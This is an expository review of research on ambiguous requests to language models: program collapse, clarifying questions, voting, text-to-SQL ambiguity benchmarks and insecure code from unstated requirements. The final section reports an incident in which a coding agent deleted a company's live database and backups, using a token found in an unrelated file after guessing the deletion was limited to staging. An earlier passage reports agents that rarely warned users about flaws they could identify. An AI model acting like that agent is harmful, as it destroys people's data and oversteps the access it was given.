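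Some of the Qwen3 results may be wrong. Its pass rates on incomplete MBPP tasks match GPT-4.1 mini's to the decimal at all four sample sizes, which looks like a copying error. The top of the 50–73% range also comes from Qwen3, and without it the range would be 50–66%. The conclusion holds even without Qwen3, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, collapsed on about 60% to 66% of the altered MBPP tasks.

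The same thing happens with ordinary questions. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, took 539 questions with a single answer and removed a key detail from each, so that nobody could answer without asking what was meant. The five models they tested almost never asked. They committed to one interpretation and often repeated it, so standard measures of uncertainty gave these questions lower scores than questions the models got wrong. All 16 measures became worse at identifying bad answers when the test included the ambiguous questions.

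### How many samples would be enough?

Ten programs may agree because the model has only one behaviour to offer, or because the others are rare. Suppose the behaviours not yet seen have a combined probability of ε. The chance that k programs in a row miss all of them is (1 − ε)^k. To keep that chance at or below δ, a tool needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

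programs, where the brackets mean rounding up. Valentin and colleagues derive the same bound for detecting disagreement. Richter and Papadakis apply it sequentially: the check stops as soon as a program behaves differently from the earlier ones, and it reports a collapse only after k programs have agreed.

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and k = 10, ε is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. So even when ten programs agree, the model's other behaviours could still have a combined probability of up to about 26%. With 25 agreeing programs the limit is about 11%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

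Richter and Papadakis estimate that drawing 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost more than $391, which they consider prohibitive for large-scale use. But that is about a dollar per task, which is not much for checking a program that will send letters to every customer.

A bigger limitation is that ε refers to how often the model writes a program, not how often users want it. If 30% of the people who type "remove duplicates" want only the numbers that occur once, but the model writes that program one time in a thousand, 300 samples will probably miss it. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 44.0% with one attempt and 52.1% with the best of 25, compared with about 85% for the best of 25 on the original descriptions. For many of the ambiguous tasks, none of the 25 attempts produced the intended program.

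Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, requires no extra computation. For GPT-4.1 mini on the original MBPP tasks, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3%.

Test inputs can also hide a difference between programs. A real user has no benchmark tests, so a tool has to generate inputs, often with the same model that wrote the programs. When Richter and Papadakis did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, detrimental collapse rose slightly on most of the altered benchmarks, by up to 14%. A model that overlooks lists containing decimals when it writes a program may also leave them out of its test inputs. On LiveCodeBench, however, the measured rate fell by nearly half with generated inputs.

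### Questions that the user never receives

Richter and Papadakis followed ClarifyGPT's procedure to simulate a conversation and see how collapse affects it. GPT-4.1 mini wrote up to ten programs for an unclear request. If they fell into more than one cluster, it asked a question about the difference, and a second model that knew the intended program answered as the user. GPT-4.1 mini then updated the request and tried again. Once all the programs fell into one cluster, it delivered one of them.

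On ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking one question raised the pass rate from 36.4% to 46.8%, and asking about four raised it to 51.3%, still 24.5 points below the score for the original descriptions. On the altered HumanEval tasks, the dialogue raised the pass rate from 71.4% to 82.9%, only 1.2 points below the original score.

The model failed on the ambiguous MBPP tasks in two ways, about equally often. In 23.0% of the tasks, its first ten programs agreed on a wrong behaviour, so it never asked the simulated user a question. In another 25.7%, it did ask but still ended with a wrong program. It based its questions on differences between its own programs, and those differences were sometimes irrelevant to the mistake. If two programs both misread the request and differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists. Once the user answers, the programs agree and the conversation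 ends with the request still misread.

Richter and Papadakis report that detrimental collapse rose from 23.0% to 48.7% during these dialogues. A dialogue ends only when the programs agree, so every task that is still wrong at the end counts as a collapse. The increase follows from this stopping rule and doesn't show that the questions made matters worse.

A real shopkeeper might do better than the simulated user, but only if the model asks her something. If it asked about empty lists, she might reply that it doesn't matter because she only wants to write to people who ordered once.

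### What a majority vote counts

Clustering is also a way of choosing a program. *Semantic Voting* (2026) describes a method that returns the shortest program from the largest cluster, preferring clusters that ran without errors. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, use a softer rule, which gives partial credit to programs that agree on some inputs. If o_{i,k} is the output of program i on input k, its score is the number of times another program returned the same output:

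$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k} \mathbb{1}(o_{i,k} = o_{j,k})$$

The rule picks the program with the highest score. With 64 programs per problem, it raised a small Qwen3 model's score on LiveCodeBench from 30.8% to 41.2%. The vote used the benchmark's own test inputs but not the expected outputs.

Voting works when mistakes are scattered and correct programs agree. When a request is unclear, programs that follow an unintended reading also agree with each other. In the earlier example, 70% of users want one copy of each number and 30%, including the shopkeeper, don't. If the model writes the two programs in those proportions, a single sample gives the shopkeeper the right program 30% of the time. A majority vote among eleven samples lowers her success rate to 8% and raises the other group's from 70% to 92%. Average success across all users rises from 58% to 67%, close to the 70% ceiling.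 A benchmark would therefore show an improvement even though nearly all the users with the less common intention would get the wrong program.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, observed this kind of harm on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Majority voting lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

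Launer and colleagues also used the vote for training, rewarding a model when its program matched the majority. Its average score on LiveCodeBench rose from 30.8% to 36.9%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 45.0%, a drop within the margin of error. The researchers attribute the lack of further progress to agreement on incorrect solutions, which the training then reinforced.

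### Possible causes

Richter and Papadakis don't determine what causes collapse, because they can't tell from the programs alone whether a model failed to represent the other readings or represented them and left them out of its answer.

The simplest explanation is that models favour the reading that is most common in their training code. Code that removes duplicates, for example, probably keeps one copy of each item far more often than it deletes every item that appears more than once. Akli and colleagues' cases, in which a changed word or a deleted limit led the model to another algorithm, fit this account, but they are exploratory. Memorisation of the benchmark problems probably doesn't fully explain the collapse, because it also occurred on LiveCodeBench problems published after January 1, 2025, which Richter and Papadakis give as the models' knowledge cutoff. None of this work has compared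 how often each reading occurs in the training data with how often a model chooses it.

Later training may narrow the choice further. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, then with rewards for good results. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through these stages. The two finished versions kept 38% and 34% of the original model's variety of meaning, averaged over 15 kinds of task. Versions that skipped the first two stages kept 93%. Rewards based on whether code passed its tests reduced variety on code tasks more than general rewards did.

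For programs, however, much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct programs, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that later training increased the variety of behaviour among valid programs, because more programs were valid. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models were too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

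These studies used ordinary tasks with fixed tests, which makes their results hard to apply to unclear requests. A program that follows a valid reading the tests don't accept fails just as a buggy program does. Training that removes mistakes could therefore also remove other valid readings. This mechanism is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

The human ratings used in training may also favour a confident answer over a question. Raters usually compare only the next reply, and Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this makes a complete answer based on a guess look better than a question, whose benefit comes one turn later. They tested a remedy in which they judged each reply by whether a simulated user eventually got the right answer. Models trained on those judgements scored 4–5% higher on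 factual questions than models trained on the usual kind. The rating method can therefore affect whether a model asks useful questions, but this doesn't establish that ratings caused the original reluctance to ask.

More direct evidence shows that ratings penalise doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model, which imitates human ratings during training, gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters also disfavoured hedging. Benchmarks also discourage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Pass@1 gives no credit for a clarifying question, since it fails every unit test.

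If models have learned not to express uncertainty, they should recognise ambiguity more often than their answers suggest. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions. Most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each one was ambiguous. But they nearly always answered when given only the question, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made requests for clarification even rarer, which is a bad sign for coding agents, whose context is full of relevant material.

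Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards taught the models not to mention ambiguity they could detect, but their experiment didn't vary the rewards. The models were also less reliable at detecting ambiguity than the paper's title implies. Most of them labelled many clear questions as ambiguous too, much as they did on Orchid, so part of their success came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous. A model that asked for clarification every time it did so would ask many needless questions.

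## How do ambiguous questions produce wrong database queries?

Database questions are useful for studying interpretations that a model doesn't mention, because researchers can write a query for each interpretation, run them all and compare the answers. A database stores facts in tables, with a row for each item and a named column for each property. Its schema lists these tables and columns. In text-to-SQL, a language model receives the schema and a question in ordinary words, then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases.

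### One request, two averages

Suppose a video shop has a table called `films`, which gives the price in dollars of a whole rental and its length in days:

| title | price | days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Film 2 | 6 | 6 |

The owner asks for "the average rental price per day", an example from Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*. One query works out a daily price for each film and averages the results:

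```sql
SELECT AVG(price / days) FROM films;
```

The films cost $3 and $1 a day, so the answer is $2.00. Another query averages the prices and the durations first, and then divides:

```sql
SELECT AVG(price) / AVG(days) FROM films;
```

This gives $6 divided by 4 days, or $1.50. Both queries run and return answers that look reasonable. Xu and colleagues point out that a query that crashed would be safer, because the owner would see the error. If she can't read SQL, she has only the number, and she can't tell from $2.00 that another reading of her question gives $1.50.

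Choices like this can change a published finding. Xu and colleagues recall an influential study of public debt that averaged economic growth within each country before averaging across countries, and found that high-debt countries shrank by 0.1% a year. With corrected data and equal weight for every year, they grew by 2.2%. (The corrections account for part of that difference.)

### Ambiguity in the sentence and in the database

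*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) distinguishes three types of ambiguity that come from a question's wording. In a scope ambiguity, it is unclear how far a word such as "each" reaches. "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean a separate list for each gym or only the activities that all the gyms share. In an attachment ambiguity, it is unclear which words a phrase modifies. In "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", the price may apply to both or only to the wellness programs. A vague question has one grammatical structure but could refer to different things. If someone asks who issued a certificate of deposit, the answer could be the bank, the branch or both.

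The database can make a plain question ambiguous too. In *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) give the example of "What is the capacity of O2 Arena?" when the table has separate columns for seating and standing capacity. Two tables may hold similar records under different names, especially after a company merges several data sources. A person's email address may be in one table and the postal address in another, so a request for "the address" may or may not require the query to combine the two tables. A state's "total rice production" may be a stored figure or a sum the query has to calculate. Standard benchmarks contain such cases by accident. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) notes that in BIRD, a large text-to-SQL benchmark, "Fresno schools" could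 mean schools in the city or in the county.

The two sources often combine. *ARCS* (2026) describes ambiguity in text-to-SQL as friction between the language and a particular schema. For example, "capacity" is ambiguous only if the database has more than one capacity, so a user who has never seen the schema can't know that her question needs more detail.

Xu and colleagues add ambiguity about how to calculate the answer, as with the two averages. One BIRD question asks for the tallest superhero, and the official answer gives one hero even though two are tied. Another asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a certain kind of transaction. The official answer is 2,260, because the query counts an account again for every matching row. Most people would surely expect each account to be counted once, which gives 55.

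### Benchmarks with several right answers

BIRD and the older benchmark Spider give each question one official query, so they can't test whether a model accounts for other readings. Bhaskar and colleagues built AmbiQT to test this by altering Spider's databases. To make a column ambiguous, they had ChatGPT suggest two synonyms for its name, then replaced the column with two new ones named after the synonyms. They made similar changes to create ambiguity over tables, combined tables and stored totals. AmbiQT has 3,046 questions, each with two valid queries. A system succeeds if both are among its top five attempts.

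ChatGPT produced both valid queries for 23% of the column questions, 37% of the table questions, 16% of those about combining tables and 9% of those about stored totals. It produced at least one much more often, in 53% to 78% of cases. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the extra attempts by ChatGPT and a smaller model were mostly small variations on the top choice. Their method, LogicalBeam, forces variety by first planning queries with different numbers of columns and combined tables, then filling in the names. It raised the shares of questions with both valid queries to 28%, 43%, 59% and 25%, in the same order.

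Saparina and Lapata considered AmbiQT's altered databases unrealistic, since a sensible designer wouldn't keep a "screenwriters" table and a copy called "scriptwriters". For AMBROSIA, they had a language model generate 846 databases in fields such as banking and hospitality, and filtered them by hand. Each database is structured so that some question stays ambiguous. The gym question, for instance, needs a class that several gyms offer. People who knew SQL then wrote most of the questions and an unambiguous wording of each reading. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions, each with two or three valid queries.

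Its strictest measure, which later papers call full coverage, counts a question only if the model produces every valid query. Llama 3 70B, the best of six models, did this for 1.9% of questions when told that questions might be ambiguous, and GPT-4o did it for 0.4%. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised the scores to only 3.7% and 4.5%.

Some of this failure was ordinary difficulty with SQL. On attachment questions, Llama 3 70B wrote a correct query for only 24% of the clear versions, so it had little chance of finding every reading of the ambiguous ones. The scope questions are better evidence of a problem with ambiguity itself. The model wrote a correct query for 90% of the clear versions but found both readings for just 2.9% of the ambiguous ones. When it found a valid reading, it treated each gym separately more than 80% of the time.

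### Writing out the readings first

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, turn ambiguous questions into SQL in three steps. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, lists the possible meanings of the question in plain words. A second copy of the model adds any meanings that are missing. A larger model then turns each meaning into SQL. To train the second copy, the researchers ran a query for each listed meaning and compared the results with those of the official queries. When none of the listed meanings reproduced an official query's result, they trained the copy to add that query's meaning.

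Later in 2025, Saparina and Lapata trained a single model with only 4 billion parameters to return readings of a question, each paired with a query (*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*). Their method, IntentRL, uses rewards instead of examples to copy. For an ambiguous question, the reward is the share of valid answers that the model finds, so finding one of two gives a reward of 0.5. For a clear question, it is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so adding two unwanted alternatives to a correct answer cuts the reward to a third.

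The table shows full coverage for both approaches. "Direct" means that the model wrote SQL without first listing meanings.

| Method | Trained on | AmbiQT (%) | AMBROSIA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, prompt only | neither | 12.3 | 0.9 |
| Meanings listed first, prompt only | neither | 26.0 | 16.9 |
| Meanings listed, omissions added | AmbiQT | 53.2 | 18.8 |
| Direct, fine-tuned | AmbiQT | 63.2 | 0.4 |
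| Meanings listed, omissions added | AMBROSIA | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| Direct, fine-tuned | AMBROSIA | 10.2 | 66.4 |
| IntentRL | AMBROSIA | 49.1 | 74.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy example answers, transferred poorly between AmbiQT and AMBROSIA in both directions. A model can do well on AmbiQT by learning to look for pairs of columns with similar names, but that doesn't help it interpret a phrase like "each gym". The model that adds omitted readings also helped mainly on the benchmark it was trained for. After training on AmbiQT, it added 27 points there but only 2 on AMBROSIA. IntentRL transferred best, although it still missed at least one reading in half of the AmbiQT questions.

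The comparison with direct prompting somewhat favors the listing method, because a 32-billion-parameter model wrote its SQL, while the direct methods used the 8-billion-parameter model throughout. Difficulty writing SQL also limited the results. Even when given AMBROSIA's human-written meanings, the larger model produced every valid query for only 49% of questions.

### Searching for a rival reading

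*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called Adversarial Intent Resolution (AIR), which requires no special training. The system first calls a language model, the "anchor", to generate the most likely meaning of the question. A second call, the "adversary", takes that meaning and searches for another that the words also support. If it finds one, the system repeats the adversary call with all the meanings so far, up to a limit of five. The system then writes and runs a query for each meaning, drops any whose results duplicate another's, and asks the user to choose among the rest.

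For the request about day spas, the anchor applies the $150 price to both the day spas and the wellness programs, and the query returns two rows. The adversary applies it only to the wellness programs, and the query returns six. The user sees both meanings with their results and picks one.

Yin and colleagues compared AIR, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with IntentRL on 440 AMBROSIA questions. When the models had access to the full database, AIR found every valid answer for 75.8% of the questions and IntentRL for 82.3%. When they had access only to the schema, as a company might require for privacy, the figures were 70.1% for AIR and 66.4% for IntentRL. These scores can't be compared with those in the table above, because 309 of the 440 questions have only one reading.

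IntentRL found more answers partly because it produced five queries for every question in this comparison. It returned more distinct answers than there were valid ones for 76% of the questions, compared with 33% for AIR. AIR returned exactly the right set of answers for 49.1% of the questions with the full database, compared with 20.2% for IntentRL. The trade-off was similar on AmbiQT, where AIR found every valid answer less often than IntentRL (43.9% versus 52.5%) but returned fewer wrong ones. AIR's prompts contain five examples from AMBROSIA, so its AmbiQT results better test how it handles unfamiliar kinds of ambiguity.

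AIR took about 40 seconds per question, and Yin and colleagues did not test its clarifying questions on users.

Dropping queries with identical results saves the user from pointless questions, but it can hide a reading that will matter later. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a business with three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order whose amount nobody has entered. A request for total revenue may or may not include pending orders. SQL skips the missing amount, so both queries return $100, and AIR would drop one. If someone then enters $50 for the pending order, the totals become $150 and $100. Liang and colleagues swapped two values in one column of AmbiQT's databases and reran the official queries. In 424 of 1,206 cases, the two queries agreed before the swap and disagreed after it. This matters little for a question someone asks once, but it can matter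 for a query that a business saves and runs every month.

### The newest models still leave readings out

Xu and colleagues tested four models available in November 2026 with 204 sets of three requests. In each set, two requests specified different interpretations, and the third could be read either way. They prompted the models to state any important assumption and to include SQL for other interpretations that the request supported.

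The models answered 80% to 98% of the explicit requests correctly. They were much worse at giving both readings for the open request, even when they had answered both explicit ones correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both in 58% of those cases, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. In 72% to 94% of the sets where a model left out a reading, it had computed that reading correctly when asked for it directly, so its answer showed less than it could do, as with the factual questions in the previous section. Ties were the hardest kind of choice to report, and no model gave both readings for more than one of 22 sets.

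Ordinary benchmarks may encourage models to answer ambiguous questions without mentioning the ambiguity. Xu and colleagues found 79 questions in the BIRD benchmark that had two valid readings with different answers. Accepting either answer raised the models' average accuracy from 25% to 57%. Training a model to score well on such questions would teach it to guess which reading the benchmark's authors tend to choose.

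Models covered more readings of ambiguous requests when they first decided whether a request left a choice open and, if it did, answered each reading in a separate call. On 111 requests that left a choice open, Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings for 70%, up from 58% without this procedure, and GPT-6 Sol for 56%, up from 42%. On 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, Sonnet 5.5 still found every reading for only 36%, and GPT-6 Sol for only 41%.

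IntentRL's 74% on AMBROSIA is surprising next to those figures, since it came from a far smaller model. The samples of questions differ, but the main reason is probably that IntentRL's model was trained on AMBROSIA and learned its conventions. When Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol returned a single answer to clear AMBROSIA questions, they matched the official answer just 65% of the time. For example, when a question asked for rooms that "can accommodate 500 people", AIR looked for a capacity of 500 or more. That makes better sense than AMBROSIA's official query, which accepts only a capacity of exactly 500, but Yin and colleagues had to count it as an error.

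### Ambiguous requests for charts

A chart requires further choices about how to display the data. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) examined 155 plotting requests from DS-1000, a set of programming problems based on Stack Overflow questions. The researchers judged 57% of them ambiguous, although the creators of DS-1000 had meant the requests to be clear. Most of the ambiguous requests left out a detail, such as the position of the legend. Others used an unclear phrase, such as a "full line" between two points, which could mean a solid line or one that continues past both points. The researchers labelled the requests themselves and agreed only moderately on a sample of 25.

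They then had two copies of GPT-4o converse. One wrote the code, and the other played the user and could see either the target chart or its code. Without a conversation, 68.4% of the programs passed the tests. When the programmer was told to be cooperative and consider what the user had in mind, the rate rose to 75.2% if the user could see the chart and 79.4% if it could see the code. The gain with the code may be inflated, since the simulated user could pass on parts of the solution. When the programmer instead tried to infer and answer an unspoken question behind each message, the rate fell to between 64.6% and 66.3%.

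A user would notice many of these mistakes, such as a misplaced legend, at a glance. But a wrong average is as hard to catch in a chart as it is when shown as a number alone.

### One answer, every answer or a question

Commercial assistants mostly return one answer or ask the user to clarify. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst refuses a question it classifies as ambiguous and suggests clearer versions, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification if the people who set it up included an instruction to do so. When these products answer, they use one interpretation of the question and state it.

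Giving a single answer and stating its assumption works when the user will read the assumption and can easily ask again. The stated assumption is usually reliable. When the models in Xu and colleagues' tests described how they had interpreted a question, the description matched the SQL at least 99% of the time. A single answer is also enough if every interpretation leads to the same decision.

Returning an answer for every reading works well when there are only a few readings and the queries only look up data. The user can compare the results and may notice a distinction she hadn't considered. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, in which one in five AMBROSIA questions was ambiguous, showing all the answers required 35 fewer user replies per 100 requests than asking for clarification. The ambiguous questions can account for at most 20 of those replies, so at least 15 came from clear questions,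 where the assistant had no need to ask. An unnecessary alternative takes only a moment to read. However, the simulated user always recognised the intended reading, and a real user may not.

The list of answers also grows quickly. Three independent choices with two options each produce eight answers, and Xu and colleagues tested only one choice at a time. Saparina and Lapata suggest that asking the user clarifying questions may work better once there are more than about five readings. Asking is also better when a query is slow or expensive, or when the answer goes straight into another program that can use only one number. But asking takes the user's time and requires someone to be there to reply.

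Once the user has chosen an interpretation, the assistant should keep the original request and add the choice as an extra sentence. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this gave the right answer 80.7% of the time. Having a model rewrite the request to include the choice, as several products do, lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points, usually because the rewrite left out another requirement.

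## When does an unstated requirement become a security hole or a destructive command?

People usually ask for a program by describing what it should do with the input they have in mind. They seldom say what it should refuse. Suppose the shopkeeper wants customers to send her photos of damaged goods, and asks for "a function that saves an uploaded photo in the uploads folder". A model might write this:

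```python
def save_photo(filename, data):
    with open("uploads/" + filename, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
```

The function works when she tries it with `vase.jpg`. But the sender chooses the filename, and two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a file named `../shop.py` could overwrite the shop's own program. The sender could also upload a script instead of a photo and, if the web server runs scripts from that folder, use it to run commands on the server. A large enough file would fill the disk. The shopkeeper would want the function to refuse all three files, but it didn't occur to her to say so.

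The program she got handles every photo from an honest customer the way she wanted. It does the wrong thing only on inputs an attacker would look for, so it passes ordinary tests. Generating ten programs and comparing their behaviour on ordinary inputs, as in semantic clustering, would probably miss the problem too.

### How often working code is insecure

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real security flaws. The researchers removed the code containing each flaw (a function, whole files or a larger part of the project) and had agents rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

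The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and resisted the attacks, at 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. The tasks came from places where developers had already made a security mistake, and the selection favoured flaws that took large fixes, so these rates are weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is on average.

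In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports data from uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they exposed and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But its code failed all four security tests because it used a parser's default settings, which let an uploaded file specify what kinds of Java object the program should create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's safe mode and passed.

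The agents did best on memory safety, where the defence is usually a small check next to the code being written, such as whether a position lies inside an array. Even there, only 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. The figure was 24.3% for path and file handling, which includes uploads like the shopkeeper's, 2.4% for flaws that let an outsider make a server fetch addresses it should refuse, and 0.7% for flaws that reveal private data. Wu and colleagues argue that defending against the last two kinds of flaw depends on a policy the description never states. For example, which customer details a page may show depends on the business, whereas a bounds check is part of careful programming.

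Veracode, which sells security tools, reports a higher average in *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Across more than 100 models, given prompts that didn't mention security, 56% of programs passed its security checks, almost the same as a year earlier. The best model in its July 2026 ranking, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. These results don't conflict with the lower scores above, because Veracode used different tasks, tested models without agent tools, and measured only security.

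### What a more precise request changes

If missing requirements cause insecure code, a more complete description should make the code safer even when it doesn't mention security. Wang, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), using 165 Python tasks that covered 33 kinds of weakness. They wrote four versions of each request, none with security instructions, and graded them on whether the goal was clear, the information complete and the demands consistent. The best version resembled an expert engineer's request. The second left some unusual cases vague, the third omitted details such as data types and error handling, and the fourth gave only a general aim and often contradicted itself.

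Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the programs. The researchers counted security flaws only in programs that worked as requested. The table also shows what happened when a model reviewed and rewrote its own code in the role of a security expert.

| Weakness | Best request (% flawed) | Worst request (% flawed) | Worst request, after self-review (% flawed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
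| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1 | 58.6 | 49.4 |
| Access control | 13.6 | 49.8 | 42.4 |
| Control flow | 14.8 | 36.4 | 27.4 |
| Management of files, memory and other resources | 18.4 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| Comparisons | 11.3 | 18.1 | 20.1 |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| Injection | 31.3 | 30.8 | 19.8 |
| Calculation | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

The simple average of the eight categories rises from 19% for the best requests to 34% for the worst. Most of that rise comes at the last step, from 23% to 34%. The worst requests contain contradictions as well as missing details, so we can't attribute the jump to missing details alone.

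Error handling had the highest rate of flaws for the worst requests, and it is also one of the details that the vaguer requests leave out. So an engineer who describes what should happen when a file is missing may prevent a security flaw without thinking about security.

The quality of the request had little effect on calculation errors and injection flaws. In an injection flaw, a program pastes a user's text into a query or command, and part of that text then runs as code. Wang and colleagues suggest that pasting the text in is the easiest way to do the job, however clear the request is. They also suggest that encryption and password handling depend mainly on whether the model recalls the right library or pattern.

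The results of self-review fit this explanation. Self-review cut injection flaws by about a third for the worst requests and by more than half for the best, but it cut access-control flaws by only 15% for the worst requests. A model can detect a dangerous pattern when it reviews its code, but it cannot look up who should have access if nobody has specified this.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Automated reviews determined whether each program was flawed, and the tasks were single functions. People graded the requests, but the paper's figures for how closely they agreed are labeled as placeholders.

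### Flaws that remain after a warning

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) found that explicit instructions barely reduced flaws in programs written by language models. Seven models wrote 3,500 programs for security-sensitive tasks, and 55.8% had at least one flaw. In 1,055 cases, Z3, a solver that searches for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions, found an input that would trigger the flaw. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool did the analysis.

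A typical flaw involved a C program that reserved memory for n integers of four bytes each:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes. A 32-bit number can't hold that total, so the total wraps around to 4. The program then reserves room for one integer and writes the rest into memory that may hold other data. Z3's proof depends on the 32-bit arithmetic the researchers assumed, but on an ordinary 64-bit computer, this particular total wouldn't wrap around.

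The researchers then had five models redo 50 of the tasks with an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The number of flawed programs fell from 162 of 250 (64.8%) to 152 (60.8%). Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse. Memory-allocation flaws hardly changed, although the models had been told to guard against their usual cause. Blain and Noiseux attribute this to training, arguing that most C code on the internet lacks the check. They didn't examine the training data, but an unstated requirement is a poor explanation for flaws that persisted after the requirement was stated.

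Newer models respond better to a warning. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code to all 450 of their tasks. The share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 15.6 and 16.9 points for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, with little change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. Given the larger gains, the 4-point result shouldn't be treated as a general limit on how much a warning can help. But more than half of the tasks still failed. Flaws that reveal private data remained almost as common as before, and a request to "be secure" doesn't specify which data are private.

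Coding agents can also copy insecure patterns from a project's existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues had five agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions with identical instructions, but similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one and unsafe in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe and 42% when it was unsafe. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across the five agents. Asking the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap, and a general security reminder narrowed it but did not close it.

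As described earlier, agents can search a project's code for details missing from a request, but Sun and colleagues show that the details they find may be wrong. When the researchers asked three of the agents to explain the flawed code the agents had written, 76.5% of the explanations mentioned following another part of the project that had a similar flaw.

The agents could often find the problem afterwards. Asked simply whether their code had any bugs, the same three agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Yet none of the five had warned the user about it in more than 11.8% of its flawed programs. (Blain and Noiseux report that models recognised 78.7% of their own proven flaws, but they showed the models only flawed code, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.)

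One way to tell whether a flaw comes from a missing requirement or from a model's habit is to state the requirement and see whether the flaw disappears. On this evidence, overflow in the older models was largely a habit, so asking for a review or running a test that triggers the flaw should help more than a longer request. Access control depends more on what the user says. If the shopkeeper wants customers to see only their own orders, she or someone else has to put that rule in the request, perhaps in a standing preamble, because general knowledge of security doesn't determine it.

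### Two deletions

An unsafe upload function does no damage until someone exploits it, but an agent that runs commands can act on a wrong assumption immediately. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database this way on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6.

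Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It authorized the deletion with a token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. In nine seconds, one command deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

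When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked. The agent wrote this after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of the cause, but it is consistent with what the agent did. The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them (Git tracks versions of a project's files). Taken literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a cloud volume, though most people would see that it should.

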